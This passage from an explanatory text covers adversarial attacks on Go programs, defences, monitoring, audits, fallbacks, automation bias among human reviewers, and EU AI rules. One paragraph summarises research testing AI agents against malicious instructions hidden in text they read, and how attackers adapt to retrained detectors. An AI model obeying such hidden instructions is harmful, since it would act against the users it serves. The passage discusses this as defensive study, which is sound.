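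Search worked much better against some other adversaries. One, which also used a form of the cyclic attack, won 81% of games against the version of KataGo from the nine-round defence when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Where more search helps little, this may be because KataGo uses the same network to evaluate every position it reaches in its search. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, searching more positions does not reveal the danger until the capture is close.

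### Attempts since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, a cyclic attack had a 23.91% probability of succeeding against this mixed network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network also played better in ordinary games. But a test on a fixed set of games measures resistance only to an attack that does not adapt. KataGo had also done well against the original adversary before the researchers retrained that adversary.

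Part of the problem is a shortage of attacks to train on. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations that a game-playing program handles badly. Because MADRID does not need to train an adversary first, it could make training against many more weaknesses practical.

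Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other outside games. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, traces a series of defences that each stopped one type of attack and then failed against another. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. It notes that if a developer retrains a detector on the attacks found so far, the attacker can repeat the search against the new detector. The most robust systems in its tests restricted where an agent could get the information it uses in an action, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

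### Secrecy and randomisation

Keeping a rule secret makes it harder to exploit only if opponents cannot learn it from the system's decisions. Timber Hill did not publish its program, but traders learned how it responded from a few trades. The Go attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never played, so someone could develop an attack on a public program and use it on a secret one. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, but human players who adapted the method won much more often.

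Limiting the number of tests can help more than hiding the code. If the email provider lets each new account receive only five messages a day, the spammer needs 20 days or 20 accounts to test 100 words. Secrecy also harms honest people, because an applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused a loan cannot correct an error in the records.

Randomisation makes a system's response less predictable. It works very well for hash tables and tests for prime numbers, where an input that causes trouble with one random choice is unlikely to do so with another. It is much less effective when the same input can cause trouble with every choice. Suppose the email filter picks a threshold of 3, 4 or 5 at random for each message. It now blocks the advert that scores 3 a third of the time, but it blocks honest messages with the same score just as often. The spammer can still get the advert through every time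 by adding one more innocent word.

Random price changes would not have protected Timber Hill either. If the program in the example had moved its prices by 0 or 2 kroner with equal probability, instead of always by 1, the same trades would still have earned 3,000 kroner on average. The profit would have varied more, which might deter a cautious trader, but not one who could repeat the trades dozens of times.

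### Retraining and redesign

Retraining is useful against opponents who keep using a known attack. KataGo's developer needed only a small share of training games to defeat the original adversary. But an attacker who adapts can build on earlier work. Training the original adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, while the adversary that beat the May 2024 version started from an existing one and took 293 days of further training. Whether retraining is enough therefore depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A spammer may move on to an easier target if each new trick works for only a day, whereas someone who can steal millions will keep paying for new attacks.

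A redesign can last longer if it removes what the attacker gains. If Timber Hill's price changes had depended on the number of shares traded, traders could not have used small trades to move the price, however well they understood the program. An email filter could give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a sender's long record of mail that recipients wanted, but new senders would then have more trouble reaching anyone.

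Changing a program's design may achieve little if the weakness remains, as it did with the vision transformer. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training a program against a population of different strategies instead of copies of itself. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it, so that they no longer have a fixed version to practise against.

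## Detecting failures in operation and limiting the harm

Timber Hill's program lost money to the two Norwegian traders for months because nobody responsible for it noticed the fault. Operators can find such faults earlier by monitoring a system while it runs, and can limit the damage by deciding in advance what the system should do when something looks wrong.

### Signals from a running system

The easiest signal to collect is the time each request takes, but an average can hide a problem. Suppose 99% of requests take 10 milliseconds and the rest take 2 seconds. The median is still 10 milliseconds and the mean is about 30, which an operator could mistake for the effect of heavy traffic. The slow requests are obvious only if the operator looks at the slowest 1% separately. The software also has to log requests when they start, because a request that hangs forever would never appear in a log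 of finished requests.

Disagreement between two methods can also signal a failure. A delivery company could run a much slower planner overnight on 20 of the day's routes and compare the results. However, if both planners use the same outdated table of driving times, they can agree and both be wrong. Evidence from a separate source, such as the drivers' actual arrival times, is a better check than a second algorithm.

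Reversals on appeal reveal errors, but they come late and miss most cases. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and win. The agency sees 50 reversals, or 0.5% of all claims, although it wrongly refused 10%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's population report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of the population is much weaker evidence.

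Every alarm also needs a threshold. A system that handles 100,000 requests a day and raises an alarm on the most unusual 1% produces 1,000 alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading them.

### A book for 23 million dollars

Implausible values are a useful sign of failure because a program can check for them immediately. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two new copies of an out-of-print textbook on sale for more than a million dollars each, when used copies started at $35.54.

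The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices automatically. Once a day, profnath changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook changed its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

a rise of about 27%. At one cycle a day, a price of 100 dollars passes 1,000 dollars after 10 days, a million after 39 and 23 million after 52. The higher price peaked on 18 April 2011. The next day profnath cut its price to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook followed with 134.97, which is again 1.2706 times as much.

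Each rule made sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more. A test of either program against a fixed competing price would have found nothing wrong. Prices spiral upwards only when the product of the two programs' factors is greater than 1.

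A maximum price of 1,000 dollars would have stopped this spiral early but missed smaller errors. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports that a week after the collapse, bordeebook was asking 956.98 dollars for a used copy, while another bookseller offered one in better condition for 197.67 dollars. A limit of three times the typical price of other copies would have caught that price too.

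A limit on individual price changes can fail. A block on rises of more than 30% would have allowed every step of the spiral, because each was 27%. A limit on the total change over a week would have stopped it, since the price doubled every three cycles.

A maximum price also doesn't stop a downward spiral. On 12 December 2014, a pricing tool called RepricerExpress cut the prices of some goods on Amazon's British site to a penny. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that cost some sellers up to $30,000. The fault lasted only from 7pm to 8pm, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), but one video games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

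The textbook's absurdly high price lasted more than a week but did little harm, because nobody was likely to pay it. An email to the seller would have been enough. An email about the penny prices, read the next morning, would have come too late, so the software would have had to block the change itself. It should also notify someone when it does this, because if it silently holds a price at the limit, the faulty rule stays in use.

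### What an audit sample can prove

Many wrong decisions look perfectly plausible, so the only way to find them is to investigate individual cases. Auditors usually take a random sample. If a share $p$ of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If auditors find no errors in 300 random cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ when $n$ random cases contain no errors. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still make almost 10,000 mistakes in that time. If the auditors find one error, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

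The calculation assumes the auditors recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns that finding no harmful events does not prove there are none, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If auditors detect only half the errors in their sample, the limit doubles to $6/n$. An auditor who checks a decision against the same faulty records the system used may detect no errors.

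An overall limit can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of claimants live near a border, and the system is wrong about half of them but right about everyone else. The overall error rate is then 0.5%, and a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. To get a limit of 1% for the border group, auditors need 300 cases from that group alone. The UK Child Benefit pilot had this problem, with only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

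The rule of three also fails against an opponent, because it describes only the cases that arrived during the audit. A spammer who finds a way past a filter next month can raise the error rate to any level. If auditors examine only payments above £1,000, a fraudster who learns this will take £900 at a time. Auditors can prevent the second problem by choosing cases at random from all payments, after the system has made its decisions.

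### Time limits and the best answer so far

A time limit stops a slow request from holding up others only if the software also stops the calculation. If a server sends an error message after 10 seconds but leaves the calculation running, the processor stays busy. If the user's program then automatically retries twice, the server has three slow requests to process instead of one. As with the object detectors described earlier, limiting the results does not help if the long calculation has already been done.

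The effect on the user depends on how the software records an unfinished case. A shopper who sees an error message can try again. But if a benefits system records a claim as refused because processing took too long, the claimant loses money. The software should instead mark the claim as undecided and pass it on. If the software uses a randomised search, it can often restart the search with new random choices.

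An anytime algorithm finds a usable answer quickly and then improves it until time runs out, so it can still return a result if it is stopped early. In the earlier example with four cities, the nearest-neighbour rule gives a tour that costs 550. An anytime algorithm would store this tour and then try small changes. Swapping the last two cities, C and D, reduces the cost to 310. If time runs out before the swap, the engineer still gets the complete tour that costs 550.

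An anytime algorithm, which returns the best answer it has found when time runs out, works for routes and timetables, where any complete answer is of some use. It does not work for proofs, because an incomplete proof does not establish the result. Anytime algorithms can also hide a lasting problem. If a delivery planner runs out of time every morning, drivers get poor routes every day, but the software never reports an error. The operator should record how often the time limit ends the search.

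### Several methods at once

Running different methods in parallel and using the first correct answer can also limit delays. Suppose method A takes 1 second on 90% of inputs and 100 seconds on the rest, while method B always takes 10 seconds. Method A averages 10.9 seconds. With both running on separate processors, the answer arrives after 1 second in 90% of cases and after 10 seconds otherwise, for an average of 1.9 seconds.

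Running both methods at once uses two processors, but the total processor time is still only 3.8 seconds on average, because the software stops the slower method when the faster one finishes. If the two methods share a single processor equally, the answer takes at most twice as long as the faster method would need alone. This limit holds for every input, including one an attacker chooses.

When a heuristic may give wrong answers, the operator can run a second method and compare the results. If each method is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. In practice, errors often coincide. MetaOpt, for example, found network traffic on which both demand pinning and POP performed badly. The operator also has to decide what happens when the methods disagree. If the system refuses every loan on which two credit models differ, all the harm from the uncertainty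 falls on the applicants.

### Declining to decide

When a system is too uncertain, it can abstain and refer the case to a person or a slower method. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, states when this is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's best answer is correct, $w$ the cost of a wrong answer and $r$ the cost of a referral. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, so the system should abstain when

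$$1-p > \frac{r}{w}.$$

If a wrong answer costs £200 and a referral costs £10, the system should refer any case where its chance of error is above 5%. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases, of which 900 have a 1% chance of error and 100 have a 20% chance. Answering all of them costs £1,800 + £4,000 = £5,800 on average. Referring the 100 uncertain cases and answering the rest costs £1,000 + £1,800 = £2,800 on average.

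The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a model assigns 97% confidence to cases it gets right only 80% of the time, the system answers them at an average cost of £40 each, when referring them would have cost £10 each. Models are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, where abstaining would be most useful.

The delay caused by a referral can also grow. If the system refers 100 cases a day and staff can process 80, then after 50 working days 1,000 people are waiting, and each new case waits more than 12 working days. An attacker could cause such a backlog by sending ambiguous cases.

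The default treatment of a payment or application during the wait can matter more than the final decision, as it did for the eligible families whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended.

### Choosing a safe fallback

A fallback is safe only in relation to a particular harm. The table gives some possible choices and their costs.

| System | Fallback | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery planner | Reuse yesterday's route | The driver, if the route is long or a road has closed |
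| Online shop | Withdraw the product until someone checks the price | The seller, who loses sales |
| Card payments | Ask the customer to confirm the payment | Honest customers, who have to wait or cannot be reached |
| Benefit payments | Keep paying during the review | The public, if the claimant turns out to be ineligible |
| Delivery robot | Slow down and stop | Other traffic, if the robot stops in the road |

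The fallback needs enough capacity to handle many requests failing at once. A bank that normally asks 1 customer in 1,000 to confirm a payment by telephone will not have enough staff if its fraud model breaks down and every customer has to call. The fallback should also not depend on the part that failed, as Cloudflare's control panel did during the 2019 outage.

Operators can test a fallback by triggering it on purpose at a quiet time. Otherwise they may not discover that it doesn't work until they need it.

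### A guarantee for decisions based on forecasts

Some algorithms use a forecast and still limit the loss if the forecast is wrong. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, but does not know how many days she will ski. If she knew, she would buy at the start for 100 days or more and rent for fewer.

Without a forecast, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. She then pays at most 199 when the best choice would have cost 100, a ratio of 1.99. No fixed rule can guarantee a single ratio below 2 that holds for every purchase price.

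Trusting a forecast gives her the lowest cost when the forecast is right, but her loss has no limit when it is wrong. If the forecast is 60 days and she skis for 1,000, she pays 1,000 in rent instead of 100.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first published in 2018, give a rule between these extremes. It has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the forecast. With a purchase price of $b$, the skier

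- buys on day $\lambda b$ if the forecast is for at least $b$ days,
- buys on day $b/\lambda$ if the forecast is shorter.

With a price of 100 and $\lambda = 0.5$, she buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. The table shows the results for correct forecasts and for the worst errors.

| Forecast | Actual days | Her cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
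| 150 days | 150 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 days | 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 60 days | 200 or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general, the cost is at most $1+\lambda$ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times that cost however wrong it is. These limits are 1.5 and 3 for $\lambda = 0.5$, and 1.1 and 11 for $\lambda = 0.1$, so trusting the forecast more lowers the first limit a little but raises the second much more. Choosing the day of purchase at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers both limits on the average cost, to about 1.27 and 2.61 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

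Software faces the same choice when deciding how long to wait for a fast method that may be stuck. Each second of waiting is like a day's rent, and starting an exact method that takes 100 seconds is like buying the skis. If a model predicts that the fast method will need more than 100 seconds, the software can switch to the exact method after about 50 seconds. If the model predicts less, the software can wait about 200 seconds before switching. The total time is then at most three times the shortest possible, even if an attacker controls the prediction.

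The same paper applies the idea to a computer running several jobs of unknown length. The computer could spend 80% of its time on the job with the shortest predicted length and divide the rest equally among all the jobs. The sum of the jobs' finishing times is then at most 1.25 times the lowest possible if the predictions are right, and at most 10 times if they are wrong.

These guarantees hold only when losses build up gradually and the loss from choosing the alternative is known. They don't cover a decision such as whom to hire, where a bad forecast leads to a single wrong choice that the system cannot hedge.

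### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many of these responses end with a person checking the case. That person may have automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The reviewer may then follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

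The AI's advice was therefore useful, but the physicians were a much weaker safeguard against its mistakes. In the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

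Reviewers did much worse in an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with advice that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

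*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI model in which harm from adopting a wrong output occurred in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. This rate is low mostly because the model was accurate. It was wrong in only 120 readings, and harm followed in 10% of those. If the same pathologists worked with a model that was wrong ten times as often, they might cause ten times as much harm.

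Automation bias also depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among experts doing something close to their normal work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts and found that wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

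Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that, in a European Commission experiment, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### What makes a review more effective

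Showing the reviewer an explanation is a common remedy, with mixed results. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Certifying algorithms return evidence that makes their output this easy to check, but a plausible paragraph about why an applicant seems risky does not.

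Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice also reduces overreliance, according to the same paper. This is only a partial remedy, since the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues had decided first and still gave up correct answers.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. An agency should therefore expect too many approvals if approving a decision takes one click and rejecting it requires a written report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making sure reviewers know they may override the system, training them on cases where it is wrong, and ensuring that working more slowly does not hurt their careers.

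Reviewers also need information that the system did not use. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which contributed to the government's resignation in 2021, officials saw only that the software had marked an application as suspicious or not. Without the reasons for the marking or any other evidence, they could hardly have detected a mistake.

An operator can measure how well human review works by mixing cases with known answers into those under review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such tests must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 40% of them, or 80. If they also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 new errors. The total is then 218 errors, compared with 200 without review.

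### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must make these systems as resilient to errors as possible, which can include using backups and fail-safe plans. They must also protect the systems against inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs.

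Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also design the system so that these people can remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

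Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

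Article 22 covers simple formulas as well as AI, but the AI Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging formula.

An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, discussed in *Better together*, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

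Neither law specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Official technical standards could make the AI Act's requirements more precise, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.
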